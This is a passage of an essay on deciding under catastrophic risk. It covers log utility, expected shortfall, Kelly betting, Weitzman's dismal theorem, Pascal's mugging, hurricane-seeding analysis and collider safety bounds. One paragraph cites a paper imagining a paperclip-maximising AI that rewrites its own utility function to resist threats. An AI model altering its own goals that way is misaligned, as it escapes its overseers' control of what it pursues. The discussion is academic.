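Logarithmic utility makes the expected utility of this game finite, but it doesn't do so for every similar game. If the prize on toss *n* is e raised to the power 2ⁿ, the utility of the prize doubles with each toss and the expected utility is infinite again. A game with infinite expected utility can be constructed for any utility function that rises without limit. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) trace this observation back at least to Karl Menger in 1934.

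A logarithmic utility curve flattens as wealth grows, so a loss lowers utility by more than an equal gain raises it. Expected utility theory defines risk aversion as this curvature. Suppose you have $100 and face an even chance of gaining or losing $50. With logarithmic utility, the gamble leaves you as well off as having $86.60 for certain, so you would pay up to $13.40 to avoid it. Economists measure the curvature by relative risk aversion, η. An extra dollar is worth 1/*c*^η to someone who has *c* dollars. If η is 0, utility is a straight line and risk doesn't matter. Logarithmic utility has an η of 1. If η is 2, the gamble is only as good as having $75 for certain.

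In the release example, a firm that is indifferent to risk would value releasing now at 38 and testing first at 77. A firm with capital of 4,000 and logarithmic utility would value releasing now at about −14, because an unsafe system would cost it three quarters of its capital. It would still value testing first at about 72.

Risk aversion is harder to defend for lives than for money, because an eleventh million dollars may do less for its owner than the first, while the eleventh person saved has as much to lose as the first. In Beckstead and Thomas's example, someone who is risk-averse about the number of lives saved would rather save 10 people for certain than take an even chance of saving 9 or 11.

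### Variance and the worst cases

For small gambles, the amount you would pay to avoid the risk is roughly η times the variance, divided by twice your wealth. If the stake in the $100 example is $10 instead of $50, this formula and logarithmic utility both give 50 cents. Variance is therefore a convenient measure of everyday financial risk. In 1952 the economist Harry Markowitz proposed that investors should find the portfolios with the least variance for a given expected return, then decide how much return to give up for less variance. His method shows why diversifying reduces risk. If two investments each have a standard deviation of 20% and are independent, a portfolio split equally between them has a standard deviation of about 14%. If they always rise and fall together, it stays at 20%.

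Variance is a bad measure of catastrophic risk because it treats surprisingly good outcomes the same way as surprisingly bad ones. These two gambles are mirror images:

| | 99% of the time | 1% of the time | Mean | Standard deviation | Average loss in the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare disaster | +10 | −990 | 0 | 99.5 | 190 |
| Rare windfall | −10 | +990 | 0 | 99.5 | 10 |

An investor who looks only at mean and variance is indifferent between the two gambles, because they have the same mean and variance. Someone with logarithmic utility and wealth of 1,000 would pay about 36 to avoid the first but only about 3 to avoid the second.

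The last column shows the expected shortfall, which is the average loss in the worst cases, here the worst 5%. For the rare disaster, one fifth of those cases are losses of 990 and the rest are gains of 10, so the average is a loss of 190. Banks have also used a simpler measure called value at risk, the loss they exceed only 5% of the time. By that measure the rare disaster looks safer than the rare windfall, because its loss of 990 happens only 1% of the time and so falls beyond the cutoff.

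In the release example, testing first cuts the standard deviation by two thirds, but it cuts the expected shortfall by almost nine tenths, from 1,140 to 125. Expected shortfall is the better measure of what testing achieves here, because the test catches most of the disasters.

Expected shortfall still needs a believable estimate of how bad the worst cases are, and sometimes their average is infinite. Suppose the chance of losing more than *x* is 1/*x* for any *x* above 1. You will lose more than 100 only 1% of the time, yet the average loss in that worst 1% is infinite. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) calls expected shortfall "not very useful" for such models, though value at risk remains finite. Risk-averse expected utility can break down in the same way, except for a decision maker with limited liability, whose own losses stop at some fixed amount. A company could therefore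 calculate a modest expected loss for itself from a technology whose expected loss to everyone else is infinite.

### Repeated bets and ruin

Suppose you can bet as often as you like, at even odds, on a coin that lands your way 60% of the time. If you stake everything each round, your expected wealth grows by a factor of 1.2 per round, but a single loss leaves you with nothing. After ten rounds, your expected wealth is 6.2 times what you started with, and you have a 0.6% chance of having any money left.

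If you stake a fraction *f* of your wealth instead, each win multiplies your wealth by 1 + *f* and each loss by 1 − *f*. In the long run you win about 60% of the rounds, so your wealth typically grows by a factor of (1 + *f*)^0.6 × (1 − *f*)^0.4 per round. This factor is highest when *f* is 20%. Choosing the stake that maximises long-run growth is called the Kelly criterion, after John Kelly, who worked it out at Bell Labs in the 1950s. For bets at even odds, the Kelly stake is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing.

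| Stake | Growth of expected wealth per round | Typical growth per round |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 1.5% |
| 20% | 4% | 2.0% |
| 40% | 8% | −0.2% |
| 100% | 20% | Total loss |

Someone who stakes 40% each time slowly goes broke, even though every bet has a positive expected gain. Even the Kelly bettor has a 40–50% chance of seeing their wealth fall to half its starting value or less at some point. Staking 10% reduces that chance to around 10% and still gives about three quarters of the Kelly bettor's growth rate.

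The economist Paul Samuelson objected that maximising growth is the right goal only for people with logarithmic utility. Over enough rounds, the Kelly bettor will almost certainly end up ahead of someone who stakes a different fixed fraction, but that person may still be right to prefer their own stake if the rare cases where they end up ahead matter more to them. Someone who cares only about expected wealth should stake everything and accept almost certain ruin. Someone with a relative risk aversion of 2 should stake about 10%, however many rounds there are.

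Samuelson was right that the mathematics of growth cannot determine how much risk to accept, but few people who understood the bet would want to stake everything on it ten times.

The Kelly argument does not apply to a choice you can make only once, because there is no long run over which wealth can grow. But ruin also takes away everything you could have done later. Suppose the firm in the release example expects to develop a new system every year for 20 years, and testing each one first is worth about 77. If an unsafe release in the first year would close the firm, it would lose roughly 1,470 in future profits as well as the 3,000. Including those lost profits reduces the value of releasing now from 38 to about 9. When a catastrophe could end everybody's future, the loss includes everything people would otherwise have done, and there is no agreed way to calculate it.

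Logarithmic utility gives an extreme answer when a loss could leave the firm with nothing, since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. If the firm has exactly 3,005, releasing an unsafe system that passed the test would wipe out its capital, so it must refuse to release even though the chance of this is only 0.2%. If it has 3,006, it would be left with 1, and releasing after a pass becomes worthwhile again, though no sensible firm would let its decision depend on one unit of capital.

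### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman's "dismal theorem" about climate change also depends on an unlimited penalty for consumption approaching zero. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) considers how much consumption people would give up today for one extra guaranteed unit in about two centuries. Apart from a discount for time, the answer is the expected value of 1/*C*^η, where *C* is future consumption as a multiple of today's. An extra unit is worth a great deal to people if disaster has made them very poor.

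If the logarithm of consumption, *C*, follows a bell curve with a known standard deviation, the expected value of 1/*C*^η is finite. An extra unit becomes extremely valuable when consumption is very low, but the probability of such low consumption shrinks faster than that value grows.

If you don't know the standard deviation, you have to average over bell curves with different spreads, and the wide ones account for most of the probability far from the mean. For example, if you are 99% sure that the standard deviation is 1 but think there is a 1% chance that it is 3, the chance of an outcome at least 6 below the mean rises from about one in a billion to about one in 4,400. Weitzman allows for spreads of any size, with larger ones less likely. More observations make a very large spread less plausible, but no finite number of them can rule it out. The averaged distribution then has a heavy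 tail, whose probabilities shrink only as a power of the distance from the centre.

The last step compares how fast probability falls with how fast the value of an extra unit of consumption rises. If the tail probabilities shrink as the tenth power and η is 2, then far out in the tail, doubling the fall in the logarithm of consumption from 10 to 20 makes the outcome about a thousand times less likely but makes an extra unit of consumption 485 million times more valuable. The product of probability and value grows without limit, so the expected value is infinite. More data moves the start of this growth further into the tail but does not prevent it. The result holds for any utility function whose relative risk aversion stays above some positive number as consumption approaches zero.

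A fall of 10 in the logarithm leaves people with 1/22,000 of today's consumption, and everyone would die long before consumption fell that far. Weitzman therefore sets a minimum level of consumption, which he derives from how much people would pay to reduce the risk of losing civilisation. This removes the infinity, but the result then depends on the value placed on civilisation, which nobody knows. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life, and η is 2. If that value, per person, is 1,000 times annual consumption, people should be willing to give up 83% of their consumption to avoid the catastrophe, but if it is 100 times, the figure is 33%.

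Economists can get a finite answer by capping the losses or ignoring the most extreme outcomes, but the answer then depends on where they set the cap or cutoff. Weitzman considered this sensitivity the real lesson of the theorem. He also thought the theorem might make a separate theory of ambiguity aversion unnecessary in such cases, because expected utility theory already gives people a strong reason to fear a distribution whose spread they don't know.

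Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that the theorem needs very strong assumptions. If the tail of consumption itself follows a power law, the expected value of 1/*C*^η, where η is relative risk aversion, is infinite only when η is greater than one plus the exponent. (A higher exponent means a thinner tail.) Using falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, Nordhaus estimated an exponent of 4.2 for falls of more than about 15% and 2.4 for falls of more than 70%. Relative risk aversion would therefore have to exceed 5.2 or 3.4, while Weitzman thought 2 was plausible.

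The two results differ partly because Weitzman assumes a heavy tail in the *logarithm* of consumption, which makes extreme poverty far more likely than a heavy tail in consumption does. We cannot tell from the historical record which assumption is right for a global catastrophe. The most extreme falls in Nordhaus's data all come from Liberia, and a country in collapse can still trade with other countries and get help from them. Nordhaus's data are good evidence that ordinary national disasters do not have tails heavy enough for the theorem, but much weaker evidence about a collapse that affects every country at once.

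Nordhaus also objected to using a utility function that falls to minus infinity as consumption approaches zero. It implies that society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of its hitting is one in 10 to the power of a million. He proposed treating zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad. The asteroid example is a convincing objection to taking the infinity literally, but the sensitivity that worried Weitzman remains, because the result still depends on how bad zero consumption is assumed to be.

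Weitzman and Nordhaus also disagreed about the climate evidence. Weitzman used 22 studies to make what he called crude guesses of a 5% chance of more than 10°C of warming and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. Nordhaus objected that averaging the extreme estimates from separate studies exaggerates the tail, and used ice-core data to argue for an upper limit of around 12°C for a doubling of carbon dioxide. Weitzman had already argued that an upper limit on temperature would not be enough, because nobody knows how much damage the highest possible temperatures would do.

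Weitzman and Nordhaus both thought the theorem might apply to other catastrophes. Weitzman's list included asteroids, pandemics and "runaway computer systems", though he felt intuitively that climate change was the most serious. Nordhaus mentioned "robotic enslavement" alongside earthquakes and financial crises as reasons to pay attention to tails. Neither estimated a probability for a catastrophe caused by computers.

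### Tiny probabilities of vast stakes

In the dismal theorem, the trouble comes from adding up ever worse outcomes, but a single outcome can cause similar trouble if it is extreme enough. Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that any chance of an eternal reward outweighs the finite sacrifices of believing in God. Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2007 and Nick Bostrom in 2009 described a version without infinities, called Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger threatens you with enormous harm unless you hand over $10. If you give the threat a one-in-a-trillion chance of being real, and the harm is as bad as losing more than $10 trillion, paying has the higher expected value. You can avoid this conclusion if you consider larger threats proportionally less believable, but expected utility theory doesn't require you to see them that way.

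*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) describes an imagined AI that cares only about making paperclips. A stranger claims to control the universe and threatens to eradicate paperclips on a cosmic scale unless the AI pays. The AI should pay even if it gives the threat a probability of only 10⁻¹², so it might choose to rewrite its own utility function to make itself immune to such threats.

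Beckstead and Thomas show that every alternative to multiplying tiny probabilities by huge values also has drawbacks. In their story, you are dying and have a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket with a 0.999 probability of ten years, then for one with a 0.999² probability of 100 years, and so on. Each trade makes the prize ten times longer and reduces its probability by only 0.1%, so each looks like an excellent deal. After 50,000 trades, you have a ticket for 10^50,000 years and less than one chance in 10²¹ of getting them.

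You have three options. You can accept the whole series of trades, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. You can refuse some trade no matter how large the prize, which they call timidity. Or you can give up transitivity and hold that each ticket is better than the one before, but that the last is not better than the first. Under expected utility theory, you are reckless if utility has no upper limit and timid if it has one. Buchak's risk-weighted theory doesn't help by itself, because a large enough prize can still make up for the lower weight on small probabilities.

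Timidity has odd consequences even when no tiny probabilities are involved. Suppose 10¹⁰ happy years already bring you close to the upper limit of value. You would then refuse to replace them with 10⁸⁰ happy years if a coin landed heads, if tails meant one extra second of misery. The value of helping people now could also depend on how many good lives there have been in distant galaxies, because those lives might already have brought the world close to the limit. Beckstead and Thomas find a limit on how bad things can get even less plausible, since extra years of suffering don't seem to matter less and less.

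Recklessness brings back the St Petersburg problem. With unbounded utility, the St Petersburg game is better than any prize it could pay. Whatever you win, you would rather swap it for another play, even though the second play is no better than the first. The paradox is weakest where it relies on our reactions to numbers like 10^50,000, which nobody can imagine. Beckstead and Thomas accept that this might explain away the feeling that recklessness is wrong, but the swapping problem remains because it is a conflict between principles.

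Wilkinson accepts the reckless answer in *In defence of fanaticism*. His main example is a choice between donating $2,000 to save one person from malaria with certainty and donating it to research that has a tiny chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible in the far future. Expected value favours the research even if its chance of success is one in 10¹⁰⁰, and Wilkinson argues for the same conclusion without assuming that expected value is the right rule.

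One of Wilkinson's arguments is about scale. Someone whose utility levels off might prefer a 90% chance of saving two people to saving one for certain, yet prefer saving a million for certain to a 90% chance of saving two million. Wilkinson sees no reason for the preference to change if every life counts equally. A person can avoid this inconsistency and still reject fanaticism, but then somewhere on the scale an arbitrarily small drop in probability must outweigh any increase in value. He also argues that a theory without fanaticism can make today's best choice depend on how well life went in ancient Egypt. He defends that argument against later critics in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*.

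The main objection to Wilkinson's conclusion is that it is very hard to believe. It implies that you should let a billion people die for a chance so small that you could be practically certain of achieving nothing. Wilkinson responds that people have poor intuitions about small probabilities, and cites research in which some people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. But that research shows people neglecting probabilities large enough to matter, so it is weak evidence that they are also wrong to neglect one chance in 10¹⁰⁰.

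In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), Bradley Monton argues instead that people who follow expected utility in cases like these will probably end up poor and close to death for no benefit, and that we should treat very small probabilities as zero however much is at stake. Part of his argument, as Wilkinson describes it, is that we live only once and don't live long enough to expect a very unlikely gamble to succeed. Wilkinson finds this reasonable for choices about your own life but less persuasive for moral choices, because many people make them and the rare successes can add up across the population.

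The biggest difficulty for Monton's rule is that the probability of an outcome depends on how finely you describe it. You can divide "ten more years of happy life" into so many slightly different lives that the probability of each falls below the threshold, and you would then ignore all of them. Dividing up risks causes the same problem. If a regulator ignored any chance below one in 10,000, it could approve 20,000 products that each had an independent one-in-20,000 chance of causing a disaster, with a 63% chance of at least one disaster.

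Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ignoring the extreme ends of the whole distribution, rather than individual outcomes, except to break ties. This avoids the problem of description, but the cutoff is still abrupt. A chance of creating 10⁸⁰ lives that falls just below the threshold would be no better than a chance of creating one life that falls just above it.

Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* develops another argument for rounding down, based on how little we can know about such probabilities. Weitzman drew the opposite conclusion from similar ignorance. He thought a disaster mattered more when estimates of its probability were vague, because vague estimates make the tail heavier. Rounding down seems sensible for a mugger's story, where you can invent an equally good reason to refuse. It is much harder to justify when a known mechanism could cause the harm,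 as with greenhouse gases.

### Which decisions depend on the tail

Most decisions don't require settling these arguments. Nordhaus suggests a check, using the example of how far from a fault line to allow building. A planner first calculates the safe distance using only earthquakes with at least a 1% chance of happening each year, then includes those with a 0.1% chance, a 0.01% chance and so on. If the distance soon stops changing much, the rarest earthquakes make little difference. If it keeps growing from 100 metres to 200, 400 and 1,000, the calculation has no best answer until someone sets a limit.

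The same check works on the release example. After testing, there is a 0.2% chance of releasing an unsafe system and losing 3,000, which reduces the expected value by 6. Suppose there are also possible harms ten times as large, a hundred times as large and so on. If each is a hundred times less likely than the one before, together they reduce the expected value by less than 1, and the firm should still test and release after a pass. If each is only ten times less likely, each larger harm reduces the expected value by another 6. Thirteen such harms bring the value of testing from 77 to below zero, and the firm should then withhold the system.

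If the unit is a million dollars, the fifth step is already a loss of $300 trillion, more than two years of the world's output. A firm that counts only money could reasonably stop there, with testing still worth about $47 million. If it counts the loss of all future generations, where to stop depends on how much those lives are worth and whether their value has a limit. Wilkinson disagrees with people who prefer bounded utility on that question.

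*Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2018) gives another reason to trust expected value in ordinary cases. The argument uses stochastic dominance, the principle that one option is better than another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some. An even chance of gaining 3 or losing 1 doesn't dominate a certain 0, because the certain 0 has a better chance of avoiding a loss. But if you care about the total value in the world, you are already very uncertain about that total, and adding enough of this uncertainty to both options can give the gamble a better chance of reaching every possible total. Many bets with a higher expected value are therefore better by a principle that almost everyone accepts. The argument does not extend to options whose advantage depends on small enough probabilities of extreme results, so it doesn't require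 anyone to pay Pascal's mugger.

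## Decision analyses of hurricane seeding and particle colliders

The probabilities and losses in the release example were invented, but analysts of a real hazard have to estimate both from limited evidence. For hurricane seeding, they had a few experiments and decades of weather records, but for particle colliders they had to estimate the chance of an event that had never happened.

### The decision to seed hurricanes

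Project Stormfury was a US government programme that tried to weaken hurricanes by dropping silver iodide into the clouds around the eye. The crystals make very cold water droplets freeze, which releases heat. Meteorologists hoped that warming the air outside the storm's core would reduce the pressure differences that drive its strongest winds. Aircraft seeded Hurricane Debbie on two days in August 1969, and its winds fell by 31% on one day and 15% on the other. The U.S. Navy and NOAA's *Project STORMFURY Annual Report, 1970* (1971) describes the results as encouraging but "by no means conclusive", because natural changes in a hurricane's winds can be as large as the expected effect of seeding.

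The project could seed a storm only if its centre had at most a 10% chance of coming within 50 miles of populated land in the next 18 hours. This rule excluded the storms that people most wanted to weaken. In January 1971, researchers from the Stanford Research Institute briefed NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, on a decision analysis of hurricane modification. Ronald Howard, James Matheson and Warner North published the analysis in *Science* in 1972 as *The Decision to Seed Hurricanes*.

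"The Decision to Seed Hurricanes" considers three hypotheses: that seeding reduces a hurricane's strongest winds by 15% on average, that it has no effect, and that it increases them by 10% on average. Under the no-effect hypothesis, the change in wind speed over twelve hours follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15.6%. The curves for the other two hypotheses are wider, with a standard deviation of 18.6%, because the size of the effect is also uncertain.

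On these assumptions, the falls seen in Debbie were between five and six times as probable if seeding helps as if it does nothing. After the two flights into Debbie, the analysts put the chances at 49% that seeding helps, 49% that it does nothing and 2% that it does harm. By Bayes' rule, those figures imply chances of roughly 15%, 75% and 10% before the flights.

Damage rises much faster than wind speed. The analysts estimated that it grows as the 4.36th power, so a 16% fall in wind speed cuts damage by more than half. They imagined a storm that would cause $100 million of damage if its winds stayed the same over the last twelve hours before landfall:

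| Change in wind speed | Damage ($ million) | Chance if seeded | Chance if not seeded | Extra charge if seeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +32% | 335.8 | 3.8% | 5.4% | 50% of damage |
| +16% | 191.1 | 14.3% | 20.6% | 30% |
| None | 100.0 | 39.2% | 48.0% | 5% |
| −16% | 46.7 | 25.5% | 20.6% | 0 |
| −34% | 16.3 | 17.2% | 5.4% | 0 |

Weighting each level of damage by its probability gives an expected loss of $116 million without seeding and $94.3 million with it, including the $250,000 cost of seeding. Seeding also makes damage less likely to reach or exceed any given level, so even a very risk-averse official who cared only about property damage should prefer it.

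But a seeded storm still has an 18% chance of strengthening by about 16% or more. Its victims would probably blame the government, which could not prove that the storm would have strengthened anyway. The table's last column shows a charge for this responsibility. A charge of 50% means the government considers each dollar of damage from that seeded storm as bad as $1.50 of damage from an untouched one. The charge adds about $16.5 million to the expected cost of seeding, bringing it to about $111 million. Seeding is still the better option, but by only $5 million instead of nearly $22 million.

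The charge greatly raises the chance of success needed to justify seeding. If the chance that seeding does harm stays at 2%, seeding without the charge has the lower expected cost when the chance that it helps is at least 3%. With the charge, that chance has to be at least 41%. A meteorologist who thought Debbie's weakening after seeding was probably a coincidence could therefore support seeding based on property damage alone, but oppose it once the government's responsibility was included.

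The charge also makes research more valuable, because officials who are close to indifferent are more likely to change their minds when they learn something. Knowing for certain which hypothesis was true would be worth $13.6 million for a single threatening hurricane, compared with about $1.2 million without the charge. By the same calculation, one more test seeding before a single storm of this size would be worth about $3 million, or twelve times its cost.

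### What became of the seeding analysis

In February 1973, *Science* printed letters about hurricane seeding under the title *Seeding Hurricanes*. The statistician Frederick Mosteller later helped to reprint the article with the letters and the replies. In *Field Experimentation in Weather Modification*, he thought all of this material still fell far short of a substantial cost-benefit analysis. Such an analysis would have to include the losses that weather modification can cause in one region while helping another, the cost of lawsuits and international disputes, and the chance that research would improve the technique.

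The government never seeded a hurricane that was about to hit land. Project Stormfury seeded four hurricanes on eight days in total, and the winds fell by 10 to 30% on four of those days, according to NOAA. The project formally ended in 1983, although the National Academies say all work on modifying hurricanes ended in 1980.

Hugh Willoughby, a meteorologist who had flown reconnaissance over the Pacific for the Navy, recalled in Gizmodo noticing that the seeded storms behaved just like unseeded ones he had seen there. An intense hurricane often grows a second ring of cloud around its eye. The outer ring chokes off the inner one, and the strongest winds weaken for a while. Seeding was supposed to cause this same process. Researchers also found that hurricanes contain too little supercooled water for silver iodide to have much effect.

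In hindsight, the 1972 analysis was weakest in its interpretation of Debbie. Its bell curve for natural changes made the two falls look surprising for an unseeded storm, but they are less surprising in a storm that is replacing its eyewall. Both falls also came from the same hurricane, so they were weaker evidence than falls in two separate storms. If seeding does nothing, the analysts' figures give a seeded storm an expected cost about $23.5 million higher than an unseeded one, and nearly all of that difference comes from blame for changes that would have happened anyway.

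That doesn't make the 49% unreasonable in 1972. The analysis put half the probability on seeding having no benefit and favored more experiments. But the tree left out the possibility that strong hurricanes regularly weaken the way Debbie did even without seeding, so the estimates of the value of research didn't account for it either.

### Cooling the sea off Florida

*Does It Make Sense To Modify Tropical Cyclones?* (Klima, Morgan and colleagues, 2011) compared wind-wave pumps, a newer way of weakening hurricanes, with making buildings stronger. A wind-wave pump is a long tube hanging from a buoy, with a valve that lets wave motion push cold deep water to the surface. Hurricanes draw their energy from warm water, so a large array of pumps might weaken a storm that passed over it. Klima and colleagues asked whether such an array would be worth the money if it worked as advertised, and did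 not try to find out whether it could be built.

They started with a storm heading for Miami, similar to Hurricane Andrew, which devastated parts of Florida in 1992. Using records of past storms, they chose three possible changes each for its direction, forward speed and wind speed, which made 27 versions. They estimated the damage from each version with a computer model used by the US emergency agency. Keeping pumps in place for a whole season to cool the sea by 1–1.5°C would cost $0.9–1.5 billion. A Category 3 hurricane would lose about 7% of its wind speed after an hour and a half over water cooled by 1°C, and about 15% after two hours.

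For this storm, seasonal pumps had the lowest expected cost. Strengthening buildings with every available measure, such as shutters and better roof fastenings, prevented almost as much damage and left a narrower range of possible costs, so a risk-averse official might prefer it. The ranking assumes that the pumps never fail. If their chance of failing is above 30%, fitting shutters to all homes and commercial buildings has the better expected value. The pumps could easily fail for political reasons, since officials might stop paying for them after a few false alarms, whereas shutters keep working for decades with little maintenance.

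The calculation assumes that a severe storm is already approaching, but a city has to pay for seasonal pumps every year, including the many years without a severe storm. The calculation is therefore much better evidence about which measures help most in a severe hurricane than about whether to buy the pumps.

Klima and colleagues discuss legal liability but do not put a price on it as the 1972 analysis did. Klima's thesis, *Does Tropical Cyclone Modification Make Sense?* (2011), suggests that the price would be substantial. Klima surveyed Florida residents, who expected modification to change a storm's path more than its strength. They reported less anger when the path stayed the same and the damage was no worse than forecast. People who understood that hurricane forecasts are uncertain reported more anger at the scientists, so explaining the odds to the public in advance might not reduce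 the charge for responsibility.

### How physicists bounded the risk from colliders

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York in 2000, some people worried that it might destroy the Earth. Physicists most closely studied a scenario involving strangelets, hypothetical clumps of "strange matter", which contains a kind of quark that ordinary atoms lack. If collisions between gold nuclei could produce stable, negatively charged strangelets, one might attract ordinary nuclei and convert them into more strange matter until the whole Earth had been converted.

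There are strong theoretical reasons to think this impossible. Physicists also wanted evidence that didn't depend entirely on theory, and they found it in cosmic rays, fast particles from space that constantly collide with the Moon, stars and each other. If such collisions produced dangerous strangelets often enough, the Moon would be gone or astronomers would see more exploding stars. A group led by Wit Busza used the Moon's survival for 4.5 billion years to calculate how large the risk could be, and another led by Arnon Dar used the observed rate of supernovae.

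The bounds depend on how closely the natural collisions resemble those in the machine. Cosmic rays hitting the Moon contain far more iron than gold, and gold nuclei are more than three times as heavy as iron nuclei. A strangelet made on the Moon would also be moving fast and might break up, while one made by two beams colliding head-on could be nearly at rest. Dar's group avoided the speed problem by considering collisions in open space, whose products would slow down and eventually end up in new stars. But the physicist Adrian Kent pointed out, as *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) recounts, that strangelets with lifetimes between a millionth of a second and a million years could destroy the Earth and still decay before reaching a star. That article also stresses that flaws in the safety case do not make a disaster likely.

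### Kent's objection to small bounds

Kent thought the reviewers had misjudged how small a bound needs to be. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied their bounds by the world's population, then about six billion:

| Basis of the bound | Largest risk over ten years | Expected deaths at that risk |
|---|---|---|
| Moon, least cautious assumptions | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
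| Supernovae, fast destruction | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
| Supernovae, slow destruction | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| Moon, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

Kent argued that nobody would have authorised RHIC if it had been certain to kill exactly 120 people, the expected number of deaths from a one-in-50-million chance of killing everyone. If a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the certain loss of the expected number of lives, then that risk would also be unacceptable. Dar's group had said this bound showed that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years, but a risk at the bound would make the Earth's destruction likely at some point during such a run. Busza's group had described a bound of about one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew this claim after Kent criticised it, but Brookhaven had already used the original version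 to reassure the public.

Alvaro de Rújula, who led a parallel review for the European laboratory CERN, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. He had a reasonable point, since a bound is the largest risk that fits the observations, and the true risk might be zero. Kent accepts this, and stresses that 120 is therefore not a forecast. The calculation tests whether the bound *alone* is reassuring enough, meaning whether people would go ahead if the risk were exactly that large. This is the worst-case rule for choosing with a range of probabilities. It fairly tests the reviewers' original claim that the astronomical evidence was sufficient, but it is a poor way to decide whether to run the collider because it ignores the theoretical evidence that strangelets of this kind don't exist.

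Kent also compared the collider with British rules for nuclear waste, which limited the risk of killing a handful of people to one in a million per year. Applying the same standard to the death of the whole population would require a risk of less than one in 10¹⁵ per year. If the Earth could support ten billion people at a time for another billion years, counting those future lives would tighten the limit to one in 10²².

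Some critics replied that such limits would stop far more than collider experiments, and that RHIC's bound was already below the risk from asteroids. The risk of an asteroid ten kilometres wide hitting Earth is about one in 100 million per year, five times the main supernova bound for RHIC. But people can choose whether to run a collider, and they have no such choice about whether asteroids exist. A better objection is that Kent's limits leave out the benefits of the research. Kent partly agrees, but answers that benefits could justify taking a risk without making it negligible, and that the laboratories had argued only that the risk was negligible.

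### When the safety argument might be wrong

The reviewers calculated their bounds on the assumption that their own reasoning was correct. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula that drops this assumption:

P(disaster) = P(disaster | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | argument flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. You think there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument contains a serious flaw and, purely for illustration, a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if it does. Then:

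P(disaster) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so making the original calculation more precise would barely change the total. If the report's figure had been 10%, the same correction would hardly have changed it.

The chance that a scientific argument is seriously flawed is plausibly at least one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals examined papers as closely as the top journals do. The supernova argument has about 30 steps, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error. Experts can also use the right theory but leave something out. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb test expected a yield of 4–8 megatons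 and got 15, because their model neglected the contribution of one form of lithium.

In 2005, after RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in its safety case. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, since nobody would be around to observe a planet that had been destroyed. They corrected for this by comparing the Earth's age with that of other planets, and concluded that the risk from accelerators was below one in 10¹² per year, so the safety case's conclusion was still right, as far as anyone can tell.

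The formula also requires the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, and there is no record from which to estimate it. For the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, Ord and colleagues suppose that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths and that the chance of a flaw is one in 10,000. The chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15%, and they think it would be too bold to assume this without further argument. A physicist could reply that most mistakes in a safety report have no bearing on whether the Earth is in danger, and that a disaster would require several speculative theories to be true at once. If the chance given a flaw is one in a billion, the correction is negligible. The formula is a good reason not to take the published number literally, but it can't be used to calculate a better one without an estimate of the chance given a flaw.

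The physicists' main answer was to add more arguments. The review of LHC black holes by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano in 2008 has three layers:

- Several physical theories imply that any tiny black hole would evaporate almost at once.
- If black holes did not evaporate, they should keep an electric charge. Cosmic rays would then have produced charged black holes that stopped inside the Earth long ago, and the Earth is still here.
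- If black holes were both stable and neutral, they would either take longer to consume the Earth than it has left, or grow so fast that they would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can see.

A disaster requires all three layers to fail. If each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that all were flawed would be one in a billion. If the chance of disaster were then one in a thousand, the total risk would be one in a trillion, which amounts to less than 0.01 expected deaths. Ord and colleagues agree that the three layers together make a much stronger case than any one of them alone.

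But the benefit of having three layers depends on their errors being independent, just as a second safety test adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. A one-in-100,000 chance that a single error undermined all three layers would make the total risk about 10,000 times higher. Kent had warned that the theoretical and astronomical arguments about strangelets were not independent, since physicists need theory to work out what the Moon's survival implies. The first two layers of the black-hole case seem especially likely to share errors, because both depend on how quantum effects work near a black hole. The evidence from dense stars is more independent, though it still needs a theory of how black holes absorb matter.

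Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was no significant risk, but they did not publish a probability. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano mentioned a figure below one in 10⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford. No one can be confident enough in a physical argument to justify a number that small. Leaving it out of the paper was sensible, but it also kept outsiders from seeing how much of the reassurance came from each layer of the argument.

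The hurricane and collider analyses show that experts can do such calculations and find the inputs that matter most, but not that anybody made a better choice as a result. Nobody knows what officials would have done about hurricanes without the Stanford analysis. Risk estimates can be checked against experience only when accidents are common enough to count, so the colliders' safe operation tells us almost nothing about who was right. A machine with a one-in-100,000 chance of destroying the Earth would almost certainly have run safely too.

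## How well risk estimates for reactors and the space shuttle matched the accidents

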